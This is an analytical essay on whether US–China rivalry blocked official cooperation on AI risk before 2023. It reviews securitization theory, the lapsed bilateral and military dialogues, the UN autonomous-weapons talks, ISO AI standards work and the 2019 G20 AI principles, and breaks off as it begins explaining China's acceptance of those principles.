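# Did US–China rivalry crowd out cooperation on AI risk before 2023?

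## What does it mean to say that rivalry crowded out cooperation?

Between 2017 and 2022 the United States and China came to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. Each government set out to lead the field, and the United States began to cut Chinese firms off from American technology. Over the same years officials and scholars in both countries worried about what AI might do to jobs, privacy and the conduct of war. Some observers believe the rivalry left the two governments without a shared official channel for discussing the risks of AI, which they would otherwise have had.

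The phrase "crowding out" comes from economics, where it describes government borrowing that takes up money private firms would otherwise have invested. Saying that rivalry crowded out cooperation means both that cooperation was missing and that it would have happened without the rivalry. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

### The rivalry, 2017 to 2022

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. That December the Trump administration's first National Security Strategy (White House, 2017) called China a "revisionist" power and listed AI among the technologies to prioritise. C4ISRNET's *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI* (2018), a defence trade press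 report, said AI was also expected to feature in the National Defense Strategy of January 2018. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the telecoms firm Huawei on its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to sell American goods and technology. In October 2019 the department added 28 more Chinese bodies, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek; its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited human rights abuses in Xinjiang. On 7 October 2022 the department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the means to make them. The law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) records that officials cited both AI and military uses.

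### Securitization

Scholars of international relations call what happened to AI in these years securitization. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver that began to develop the idea in the late 1980s. They started from the premise that an issue becomes a security problem only when somebody labels it as one. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) quotes the school's definition, in which an actor "uses a rhetoric of existential threat" and so takes an issue out of normal politics. The actor is usually a leader or an official with the standing to be believed. The thing supposedly in danger, often the state itself, is called the "referent object". An audience has to accept the argument, and if it does, it allows exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that it would not normally tolerate.

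According to E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introductory textbook chapter, a speaker who securitizes an issue typically describes a threat to survival, warns that a point of no return is close, and offers a way out. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande told the French that their country was at war and announced border controls and a state of emergency. The French accepted this, but if they had refused, theorists would call his speech only a failed "securitizing move".

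The theory's main weakness is its account of the audience. Balzacq and his co-authors point out that the Copenhagen School never settled who belongs to the audience or how a researcher can tell that it has agreed. One proposal is to look for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees, so a researcher would still have to decide how much change shows agreement. A more useful idea for AI is the distinction between moral support and a formal mandate, which they take from work on the Iraq war. In 2003 Tony Blair lacked moral support from the British public but obtained a formal mandate from Parliament.

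In the United States, the clearest securitizing move on AI came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up and which delivered its final report in March 2021. Its leaders, Schmidt and Work, followed the pattern almost exactly in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They wrote that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that its options were narrowing. The way out they proposed included a new technology council, $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. They also named their audience, writing of a duty to convince the leaders of the US government.

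That audience largely agreed. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) notes that legislation in Congress took up the commission's recommendations. But budgets and advisory councils are ordinary politics. Export controls fit the theory better, because the law exempts them from the public notice and comment that American agencies normally have to allow before they make a rule. The commission also did not ask for a complete break with China. Jodi Xu Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that it thought the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research".

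China's State Council wrote in its 2017 AI plan that AI was "a new focus of international competition" and that China must seize the initiative to protect its national security, though most of the plan concerns industry, research and public services. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government used the language of security to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This language drew on old anxieties about technological backwardness and on the need for regime security, meaning the Communist Party's hold on power, and tension with other great powers reinforced it. According to Bartley, however, local governments put economic gains ahead of Beijing's security aims, and firm central coordination began only in 2022, partly in response to American export bans.

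Both sets of speakers were addressing domestic audiences. They talked about rivalry to secure funding and persuade officials, so their statements are not direct evidence of what either government would have said to the other in negotiations. Securitization also advanced considerably in both capitals between 2018 and the end of 2022, so if it was crowding out cooperation, the effect should have grown over that period.

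Some talk of AI and security is compatible with cooperation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 American texts and distinguished the language of threat from the language of risk. Threat language needs an adversary and calls for urgent, exceptional action. Risk language describes diffuse harms that governments can manage with rules and monitoring, and a rival can take part in that. In one form of securitization, called "macrosecuritization", the thing to be protected is humanity as a whole. Several of the texts date from 2023 and 2024, so the findings are limited evidence about earlier years, but the distinction applies equally well to those years.

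### What governments meant by AI risk

Much of today's debate concerns frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable general-purpose systems through misuse or loss of human control. Before 2023 this was barely on official agendas. In its 2017 plan, the State Council listed concerns about employment, privacy, effects on law and social theory, and strains on international relations. It told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The plan came closer to frontier risk in naming "robot alienation and safety supervision" as common international problems that deserved study, but the State Council did not explain what it meant by "alienation". White papers from Chinese standards bodies in 2018 and 2019 did mention systems that might threaten human safety and algorithms that might improve themselves, but these were technical papers, not instructions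 for diplomats.

The White House's 2017 strategy treated AI mainly as a field in which to excel. By 2021, Schmidt and Work were warning of AI-driven disinformation, cyberattacks and cheap armed drones, and Klare's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021) highlighted the commission's concern about escalation. The fear is that automated systems on two sides could react to each other faster than commanders can step in, turning a minor clash into a war nobody chose. *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a Brookings report from early 2019, described a hypothetical case of this in the South China Sea. It also discussed the risks of election interference, the export of surveillance technology and mass unemployment.

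Most of the rest concerned ethics and bias. A Chinese expert committee on AI governance issued eight principles, including fairness, privacy and controllability. Researchers from the two countries were reaching similar conclusions at conferences both attended.

Some people outside government went further. An Gang, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, asked in December 2019 who would come to the rescue if an AI system's own decisions caused a crisis (An (2019), in *The Future Has Come. Cooperation Hasn’t*). But ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, and neither government had really taken up runaway AI in these years, so the absence of talks on it tells us little about the effect of rivalry. Military accidents are a fairer test, because both sides already had reason to worry about them.

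### Channels and confidence-building measures

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official, and the participants are serving officials who speak for their governments and can make commitments on their behalf. Track 2 participants are people such as academics, retired generals and former ministers. They cannot commit their governments to anything, so they can try out ideas that an official could not safely voice. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials, who attend in a personal capacity. Ideas can move from one track to another. Brookings suggested that talks on election interference might have to start at Track 2 and "mature over time into official channels", because American officials suspected China of breaking an earlier promise on cyber-espionage.

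Track 1 dialogue, in which officials speak for their governments, can be multilateral as well as bilateral. It includes negotiations between American and Chinese diplomats over the same text at the G20 or the United Nations, even if the two sides never meet alone. Some sweeping statements about missing dialogue leave out such talks.

Official talks between rivals can most plausibly produce confidence-building measures, which are modest steps that make each side less likely to misread the other, without limiting either side's forces. Examples include a hotline between leaders and advance notice of a missile test. For AI, *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao 2026) proposes that the two countries exchange information about system failures and accidents, and keep lines of communication open in a crisis. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, says that Western officials tend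 to think such mechanisms build trust over time, while Chinese officials more often think trust must come first. If that is right, hostility between the two countries can make American officials want a hotline and Chinese officials reluctant to set one up.

### Three versions of the claim

In its broadest form, the claim is that the two governments shared no official forum in which the risks of AI came up. Hardly anyone argues this explicitly. Xiao comes closest, complaining that some countries are writing the rules through their alliances and shutting China out. But Xiao is describing 2026, and China could be excluded from some forums while still sharing others with the US. A single meeting or text from before 2023 would refute the claim, provided that both governments took part officially and that it covered the risks of AI. The obvious places to look are the G20 AI Principles of 2019,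 UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics, and the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. To confirm the claim, a researcher would have to check every such forum and find no example.

A narrower claim is that the two governments had no bilateral official channel, whatever they did in larger gatherings. Brookings wrote in 2019 that senior official communication on AI "lags significantly behind" the technology's likely effects, and the retired US general John Allen has remarked on the lack of talks between the governments. A lag is not quite an absence, so the Brookings sentence supports the claim only loosely. A dated meeting at which serving officials of both countries discussed the risks of AI on their governments' behalf would refute it, but the extent of the discussion matters. A standing dialogue with its own agenda would refute it completely, while a single remark about autonomous weapons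 in a general defence meeting would only weaken it. Track 2 meetings do not count against it at all. The evidence for the claim is bound to be partly negative: official summaries that never mention AI, and testimony from people who would have known about any talks. Because governments sometimes talk in secret, the testimony is stronger evidence than the lack of any mention in the summaries.

The full crowding-out claim is also causal, meaning that a channel would have existed without the rivalry. This version has the most support in print, but its supporters offer less evidence for the years before 2023 than their confidence suggests.

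Xiao argues that securitization and a "trust deficit" kept the two countries from acting on shared worries, since each side judged any cooperative proposal by whether it would help the other. Xiao is close to the subject and the mechanism is plausible, but Xiao does not identify a particular proposal that failed for this reason. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argues that technology companies are largely to blame because they promoted the idea of a race with China to win contracts and fend off regulation. It quotes Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI, who says that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". The article's pre-2023 evidence is about lobbying in Washington. This shows that the race story was circulating early, but the examples of harm to diplomacy come from later years.

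An is the best witness of the three because only An was writing at the time. Given the state of relations at the end of 2019, An thought cooperation in AI development "virtually impossible". Yet in the same article, An calls dialogue between the two countries possible and suggests topics for it, including rules for new technologies and arms control. An's pessimism was mainly about developing AI together, which is a separate undertaking from talking about its dangers.

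We can't observe the same years without the rivalry, so the evidence has to be indirect. The strongest evidence would be a proposal for official AI talks that one government made and the other rejected because of the wider rivalry. If neither government ever proposed talks, indifference is a simpler explanation. If rivalry crowded out cooperation, contacts should also have declined as the rivalry intensified, so a channel that opened while relations were getting worse would count against the claim.

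Comparisons also help. If the United States had official channels on AI risk with friendly countries in, say, 2019 but none with China, rivalry looks like the cause. If it had none with friendly countries either, the subject was probably too new. We can also compare AI with other subjects the United States and China discussed. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that governments should not sponsor cyber-espionage for commercial gain. American officials later doubted that China was keeping its word, but the two leaders had reached an official understanding in a field where their countries were already at odds.

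The two governments' statements about cooperation deserve only a little weight, because such statements are easy to make. The White House said in its 2017 strategy that it was ready to cooperate with China "across areas of mutual interest", and China's State Council promised the same year to deepen international cooperation on AI laws and rules. These statements do show that neither government had ruled out talks at the start.

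A last difficulty is that rivalry can create the need for talks as well as block them. Brookings argued that the danger of unintended escalation should push both sides to set limits on AI in war. Two countries that did not expect to fight would have little use for an AI hotline. Without the rivalry, there might have been more joint work on ethics and technical standards, but no more talks on military AI than took place. Rivalry could therefore have crowded out cooperation on one kind of risk but not another.

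## Did the two governments have any official place to discuss AI?

American and Chinese officials held many regular talks in 2016. By 2019 most of the civilian talks had stopped, and in August 2022 China cancelled several of the remaining military ones. Published accounts of these talks do not mention AI. The two governments did discuss it in larger international meetings, most seriously at the United Nations in Geneva.

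### The Strategic and Economic Dialogue

The main channel under President Obama was the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an annual meeting of cabinet-level officials that began in 2009. The eighth and last took place in Beijing in June 2016. *Friction and Cooperation Advance Simultaneously* (Glaser and Viers, 2016) counts 120 agreed "outcomes" in the document that officials issued afterwards. The subjects the paper lists range from North Korea and nuclear security to customs, health and agriculture, but do not include AI.

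Officials could discuss very specific topics in this forum, including narrow technical concerns. The State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic & Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2016) includes plans for zero-emission buses, tests of smart electricity grids and the protection of sea turtles.

Obama and Xi met in Hangzhou that September. Xinhua's *Chinese Outcome List of the Meeting Between the Chinese and U.S. Presidents* (2016) does not mention AI in its passages on innovation, cyber security or military confidence-building. The innovation passage deals with patents, trade secrets and market access. The cyber security passage covers a high-level dialogue on cybercrime and a new group of senior experts on how states should behave in cyberspace, which had just met for the first time. The presidents also reaffirmed two military confidence-building measures, one on giving notice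 of major military activities and one on safe conduct when ships and aircraft meet.

Another set of talks, the Strategic Security Dialogue, would have suited military AI better because it brought diplomats and senior officers together. Antony Blinken, then deputy secretary of state, and Zhang Yesui, China's executive vice foreign minister, led a meeting on 19 May 2016, according to an official account in the University of Southern California's exchange database (USC, 2016). The Pentagon's top policy official and a Chinese lieutenant general also took part. A sixth full round followed in Beijing on 6 June. Glaser and Viers found little reporting on either meeting, but thought the officials had probably discussed maritime disputes, Korea, nuclear weapons, missile defence, and cyber and space security.

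The lack of any mention of AI in 2016 is weak evidence about rivalry, because neither government had yet made AI a priority. China did not publish its national AI plan until July 2017. But it does mean that no known discussion of AI was lost when these dialogues ended.

### The four dialogues of 2017

Presidents Trump and Xi replaced the Obama-era arrangements with four dialogues at their first meeting, in Florida in April 2017. The dialogues covered diplomacy and security, economics, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and social and cultural issues. All four met that year.

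The economic dialogue went badly. Conexión INTAL (2017), a trade publication of the Inter-American Development Bank, lists steel, aluminium, poultry and services among its topics. According to Business Standard, the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, opened the July meeting by scolding the Chinese side over the trade imbalance, and the two delegations could not produce a joint statement. In March 2018 a senior Treasury official, David Malpass, said his department had "discontinued" the dialogue. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.S. official: 'Misspoke' on China talks* reports that he withdrew the remark within hours. The dialogue nevertheless did not meet again. The South China Morning Post's *US-China economic talks ‘infinitely far away’ with ‘emphasis on competition over cooperation’* reports that the Biden administration did not plan to revive regular economic talks.

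The law enforcement and cybersecurity dialogue met once, in October 2017. The Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) lists four topics: the return of illegal immigrants, drugs, cybercrime and fugitives. Cybercrime came closest to AI. Officials reaffirmed the 2015 understanding on commercial hacking and agreed to keep using a hotline for serious incidents. They hoped to meet again in 2018 to measure progress but never did. The social and cultural dialogue also met only once.

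The Diplomatic and Security Dialogue was the most likely place to discuss military AI. It brought together the US secretaries of state and defense and China's most senior foreign policy official. According to the White House, when Trump visited Beijing in November 2017, the two sides promised exchanges on space security, cyberspace and nonproliferation before the dialogue's next round. The list did not include AI, although it covered newer strategic problems and China had published its AI plan four months earlier.

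The second and last round took place in Washington on 9 November 2018. In *Remarks by Secretary of State Michael R. Pompeo*, Pompeo (2018) spoke to reporters afterwards about North Korea, Iran, the South China Sea, Taiwan and religious repression in China. He also mentioned "risk reduction in times of crisis", which could have included AI, but he did not link it to AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Yang Jiechi and Wei Fenghe Attend the Press Conference* (2018) covers trade, military relations, Taiwan, the South China Sea and human rights. Both accounts describe a press conference, where each side chose what to publicise, so a brief exchange about AI could have gone unreported, though a formal agenda item would have been less likely to.

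None of the four dialogues met in the first eight months of 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Relations*, a September 2019 briefing for Congress. It suggests two reasons, rising tension and unfilled senior posts in the Trump administration, though the second is unrelated to China.

The governments were still talking. By then their trade negotiators had held twelve rounds of talks, and Trump and Xi had met five times. But the governments no longer held broad, scheduled meetings where officials could give a new subject half an hour without first agreeing that it deserved its own dialogue.

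### The military talks

Military contacts lasted longer. The Congressional Research Service listed the main ones as they stood in September 2019, apart from the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue:

| Talks | Set up | Years they met, from 2009 | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Consultative Talks | 1997 | 2009–2014 | Senior policy talks, dormant after 2014 |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement talks | 1998 | 2009–2018 | Safety at sea and in the air |
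| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | 2006 | 2009–2018 | Planning the year's military exchanges |
| Asia-Pacific Security Dialogue | 2015 | 2015, 2017, 2019 | Regional security |
| Joint Staff Dialogue Mechanism | 2017 | 2017 | Reducing the risk of miscalculation |

The number of engagements of all kinds between the two militaries fell from 30 in 2016 to 12 planned for 2019. The Pentagon also narrowed its aims from building trust and cooperation to reducing risk. In principle, this should have made it easier to put AI on the agenda, because an accident involving an automated weapon is the sort of risk such talks are meant to reduce. But a 1999 law limited what American officers could discuss. It bars military contacts that would give China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), damaging insight into any of 12 areas of American operations.

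The Joint Staff Dialogue Mechanism looked the most promising. American officials told Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, that direct contact between three-star officers would help "reduce the risk of miscalculation". The mechanism met in 2017. In September 2018 the United States sanctioned the Chinese military's equipment department for buying Russian arms, and sold weapons to Taiwan. China suspended the mechanism in response.

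China had also cut off military contact for nearly a year in 2010, after an earlier arms sale to Taiwan (The Diplomat, 2018). The military talks were fragile well before either country treated AI as a security matter, and disputes over Taiwan were the usual reason they broke down.

A maritime safety meeting planned for December 2020 did not take place, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations*. The policy coordination talks were held by video on 28 and 29 September 2021. In the Department of Defense's *Readout of U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2021), a spokesman described a "frank, in-depth, and open discussion on a range of issues" but named only one, the need to keep channels open. The statement is so short that its omission of AI is almost no evidence of whether the two sides discussed it.

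A better opening seemed to come two months later, at a video summit in November 2021. Biden and Xi agreed to consider talks on "strategic stability", which means keeping either side from having a reason to strike first. Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Honolulu, expected the talks to cover nuclear weapons, missile defence and perhaps space and cyber. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted teams that cut across "security, technology, and diplomacy", which would have left room for AI. The talks had not begun when relations broke down again the following summer.

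China announced eight countermeasures on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists three cancellations, all military: talks between theatre commanders, the policy coordination talks and the maritime safety meetings. China also suspended cooperation on illegal immigrants, criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change. The policy coordination talks did not resume until January 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks*.

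In August 2022, China closed meetings in which somebody might have raised AI, but there is no sign that anybody had been discussing it there. It is therefore too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that the two countries lost their chance to talk about military AI at that moment. The list of what China cut off also offers a little evidence that there were no AI talks to lose. China was looking for cooperation whose loss the United States would feel, and was willing to include climate change, so a working dialogue on AI would have been an obvious addition.

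### What insiders said at the time

Several people who would have known about any official talks on AI described the situation while it lasted.

In December 2020, John Allen, the retired general who was then president of the Brookings Institution, wrote in a joint article of a "marked absence" of any "sustained" official dialogue between the two countries on AI and national security (Fu and Allen, 2020, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*). He also described "a breakdown in direct communication across a range of issues", so in his view the lack of dialogue on AI was part of a wider problem. The word "sustained" leaves open the possibility that officials occasionally discussed AI in other meetings. Allen was writing only about national security, not ethics or commercial standards.

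His co-author, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged the two countries to "start official discussions" on international norms for AI, so she probably knew of none. Allen and Fu had spent 15 months helping to lead unofficial talks on military AI between Brookings and Tsinghua University. They had some reason to stress the lack of official talks, since their own meetings were meant to fill that gap. But they were well placed to know about any official talks, and they came from opposite sides.

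In March 2021 the NSCAI, the congressional commission on AI, recommended in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that the United States discuss AI's effect on crises in its existing strategic security dialogue with Russia, and create an equivalent dialogue with China. The commissioners wrote that there was none with China because it had "resisted U.S. attempts to establish one for nearly a decade". They wanted officials to use the new dialogue to warn of the dangers of deploying unsafe systems, press for rigorous testing, and compare views on how a conventional conflict might escalate. Klare reports that in November 2020 a group of arms control experts had urged the commission to back such talks.

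The commissioners' claim of "nearly a decade" is hard to reconcile with the record. The Strategic Security Dialogue had held its sixth round in June 2016, less than five years earlier, with a Chinese general and a senior Pentagon official taking part. Perhaps the commissioners did not consider those meetings substantial. They asked for a "meaningful" dialogue with China and may have meant something closer to the detailed nuclear arms talks with Moscow, but they did not explain. Their statement is reliable evidence that no such dialogue existed in early 2021, but not that China had refused every strategic conversation since 2011.

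The commissioners also saw signs that China was becoming interested in formal talks on military AI. They cited Chinese experts' active participation in Track 2 meetings as evidence.

The most specific testimony came in 2022 from Gregory Allen (not John Allen), a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), he disclosed that the Defense Department had twice asked the Chinese military for a dialogue on AI risk during his time at the Pentagon. Both times, the Chinese side refused to allow the topic on the agenda. The requests were not classified, but the US government had never publicly acknowledged them.

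AI was missing from at least two agendas because one side kept it off, so its absence from the official summaries doesn't mean that nobody had thought of discussing it. A lack of meetings was also not the only obstacle, since there were meetings where the Pentagon could try to put AI on the agenda.

Gregory Allen did not say when the requests were made or for which meetings, and he was an American official describing Chinese behaviour. He contrasted the refusals with friendly public statements from China, including a 2020 newspaper article in which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, wrote that the two countries would need more rules on AI. Allen's explanation was that China gained a good reputation by calling for dialogue but would have had to give something up to take part. The Pentagon was already publishing a good deal about its own safety work, so China had little to gain from asking.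 This explanation is plausible, but Allen inferred it, and he reported no reason given by the Chinese military. The refusals alone therefore do not show that the wider rivalry was the cause.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

While the Pentagon was failing to get AI on to a bilateral agenda, American and Chinese diplomats were negotiating about it in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members began informal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to all the treaty's members, and its delegates speak for their governments, which makes it an official channel.

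The group works by consensus, so any single member, including the United States or China, can block a text by objecting. This makes agreement rare and usually vague, but both the American and Chinese governments have accepted any text the group adopts.

They did so in 2019, when the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. Members had agreed on ten the year before and added one on the interaction between people and machines. Under the principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review the legality of new weapons and guard against hacking, theft by terrorists and the spread of the technology. They should also assess and reduce risks while they design, test and deploy a system. The principles are not binding,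 and each government can decide how much human control is enough. But they are a joint official statement about the dangers of AI in war, made the same year the United States blacklisted Huawei.

The members could not agree on what should come next. In April 2018 a bloc of states was calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* put their number at 26. Campaigners for a ban counted China among them but noted that it wanted to prohibit only the use of such weapons, which would leave states free to develop and build them. China had taken a similar position in a 2016 paper.

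China's definition narrowed the ban further. In a paper to the same 2018 meeting, its delegation gave five features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough of a payload to kill.
- It operates without any human intervention throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what humans expect.

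This definition would exclude a drone that picked its own targets if a commander could call it back. It would also exclude almost any weapon a military might want, since few militaries would buy one they could not switch off. China could therefore support a ban while giving up very little. Gregory Allen pointed out that Chinese companies, some of them owned by the military, were meanwhile exporting weapons they advertised as capable of lethal autonomy.

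The United States opposed any new treaty. Its delegates argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive had required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser test than direct human control. The NSCAI backed this position in 2021. It judged that nobody could yet verify an arms control agreement on AI, and Klare quotes its warning that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". Late that year the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead.

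Defense One had predicted trouble for the weapons talks. An earlier UN group on information security had agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, but later broke down when the great powers' views diverged. The weapons talks followed much the same course. At the treaty's review conference in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The United States, Russia and India were among those opposed, and the members agreed only to keep talking the following year.

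This stalemate was about whether to restrict a useful type of weapon, and it would probably have existed even if the United States and China had been on good terms. The United States was on the same side as Russia about a treaty, and China's formal position was closer to that of the campaigners.

The Geneva group had serious limits as a substitute for bilateral talks. It dealt only with weapons that select and attack targets, which left out much of what worried people about AI and war. Gregory Allen gave the example of a Chinese early-warning system that wrongly reports an American attack and sets off a real one. That system fell outside the group's subject because it is not an autonomous weapon. Allen also argued that Chinese diplomats cannot speak with authority for the PLA, which belongs to the Communist Party rather than the government. If he is right, American officials could negotiate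 with China in Geneva for years without hearing from the people who would operate the weapons.

### Technical standards

Engineers from the two countries had a separate forum, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It is an AI standards subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two bodies created it in late 2017, and it held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018.

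The subcommittee is the world's main committee on AI standards, and its members are national standards organisations, each with one vote. China takes part through the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency. The American member is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit that coordinates companies, universities and federal agencies. The institute also provides the secretariat, which organises the work and circulates drafts. It ran the subcommittee together with the first chair, Wael William Diab, a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese company that the US government would blacklist a year later.

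After the US blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could legally share technical information in standards meetings that Huawei attended, and some held back. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules to allow such exchanges because it did not want American firms to lose influence over standards. The rivalry disrupted this cooperation for about a year, but it also gave the US government a reason to restore it.

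SC 42 passes a draft international standard if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Because it does not need unanimity, it can finish work more easily than is possible in Geneva. By the end of 2022 the subcommittee had published technical reports on trustworthiness, bias, the robustness of neural networks, and ethical and societal concerns. It had also issued full standards on AI terminology and on how to describe a machine-learning system and, with another subcommittee, guidance for company boards on overseeing their organisations' use of AI. Its standard on managing AI risk came out in early 2023.

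Much of this is about risk. The report on robustness, for instance, surveys ways to test whether a neural network keeps working when its inputs change. But the standards are voluntary, and the people who write them are mostly engineers from companies and research institutes. They can agree on what "bias" means or how to test a system, but they can't promise that a government will give warning of an exercise or answer a hotline. The American delegation did not speak for the US government, so SC 42 is hard to classify as official talks.

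### Which versions of the claim survive

The two governments shared an official forum in which the risks of AI came up, so the broadest version of the claim, that they had none, is false. In the Geneva group, serving diplomats from both countries discussed the dangers of autonomous weapons over several years and accepted a common text in 2019. The two countries also kept cooperating on technical work through SC 42, though a sceptic could reasonably refuse to count it as a channel between governments.

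The narrower claim that the two governments had no official bilateral channel on AI is well supported if "channel" means a regular dialogue. Published accounts of the bilateral talks do not mention AI, and John Allen, Fu Ying and the NSCAI all wrote as though no such dialogue existed. Gregory Allen's account is stronger evidence, because he knew of two attempts to start one, both of which had failed. An official may have raised AI in passing at a meeting whose contents neither side published, particularly in the military talks, where the summaries give little detail. John Allen's wording allows for this, but a passing mention would make little practical difference.

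For much of the period, the two governments held official meetings but had no agreement to put AI on the agenda. They had a cabinet-level security dialogue until 2018, and their defence officials met as late as September 2021. The Pentagon tried to use the military channel to discuss AI, but the PLA would not.

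## What did China's support for the G20 and UNESCO texts amount to?

Chinese officers would not discuss AI risk with the Pentagon, but Chinese civilian officials twice accepted broad international texts on it. In June 2019, China and the rest of the G20, a forum of 19 large economies and the European Union, backed a set of AI principles. In November 2021, China and the other members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Neither text is binding. The United States accepted the first but was not a UNESCO member in 2021, so only the G20 principles are an agreement between the two countries.

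### From the OECD to the G20

The G20 principles began at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies that does not include China. An OECD committee on digital policy drafted the text with help from a group of 50 experts. The group met four times between May 2018 and March 2019, according to Informa Connect. All 36 OECD members signed up to the text on 22 May 2019. CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* lists six other countries that signed up: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

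By then 13 of the G20's 19 member countries had accepted the principles. Japan, which chaired the G20 that year, had to win over the other six: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. It had less than three weeks before trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June.

The timing looked bad for an agreement, because in May 2019 the United States had raised tariffs on about $200 billion of Chinese goods and blacklisted Huawei. AI had also never been on the G20's agenda. As the ministers gathered, The Japan Times expected consensus to be difficult on some issues because members' interests clashed, "most notably the U.S. and China", though this referred mainly to trade. The newspaper also noted that China and Russia had not signed the OECD principles. The ministers reached a deal the next day. *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade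 and Digital Economy* (2019), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes it as the G20's first agreement on AI principles.

The ministers attached the principles to their *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (G20, 2019). There are five:

- **Inclusive growth and well-being.** People who develop and use AI should aim for results that benefit people and the planet, such as less inequality.
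- **Human-centred values and fairness.** They should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and keep safeguards such as the ability of a human to decide.
- **Transparency.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should be able to challenge the result.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** A system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without "unreasonable safety risk". Its operators should keep records of data and decisions, and manage risks at every stage of its life.
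- **Accountability.** Those who build and run a system should answer for how it works.

The second half of the OECD text contains recommendations for governments to fund research, open up datasets, give companies controlled settings in which to test AI, retrain workers, and cooperate with other governments on standards and shared knowledge. The G20 "supports" the five principles, which are addressed to the builders and users of AI, but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments. In diplomatic language, that means acknowledging them without endorsing them.

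They did not explain why. One recommendation was that governments should work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora", which may have been awkward for six countries that had not signed the OECD text. But G20 digital ministers supported both halves when they met by video on 22 and 23 July 2020 (dates from Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*). In their declaration, reproduced in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers Agree to Realize Digital Technologies*, each member promises to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", which leaves a government free to do very little. Still, China and the United States moved slightly closer on AI in the same week that the United States ordered China to close its consulate in Houston.

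### Why China could accept them

No participant seems to have published an account of how the Japanese hosts persuaded China, or whether it needed persuading. There are some clues.

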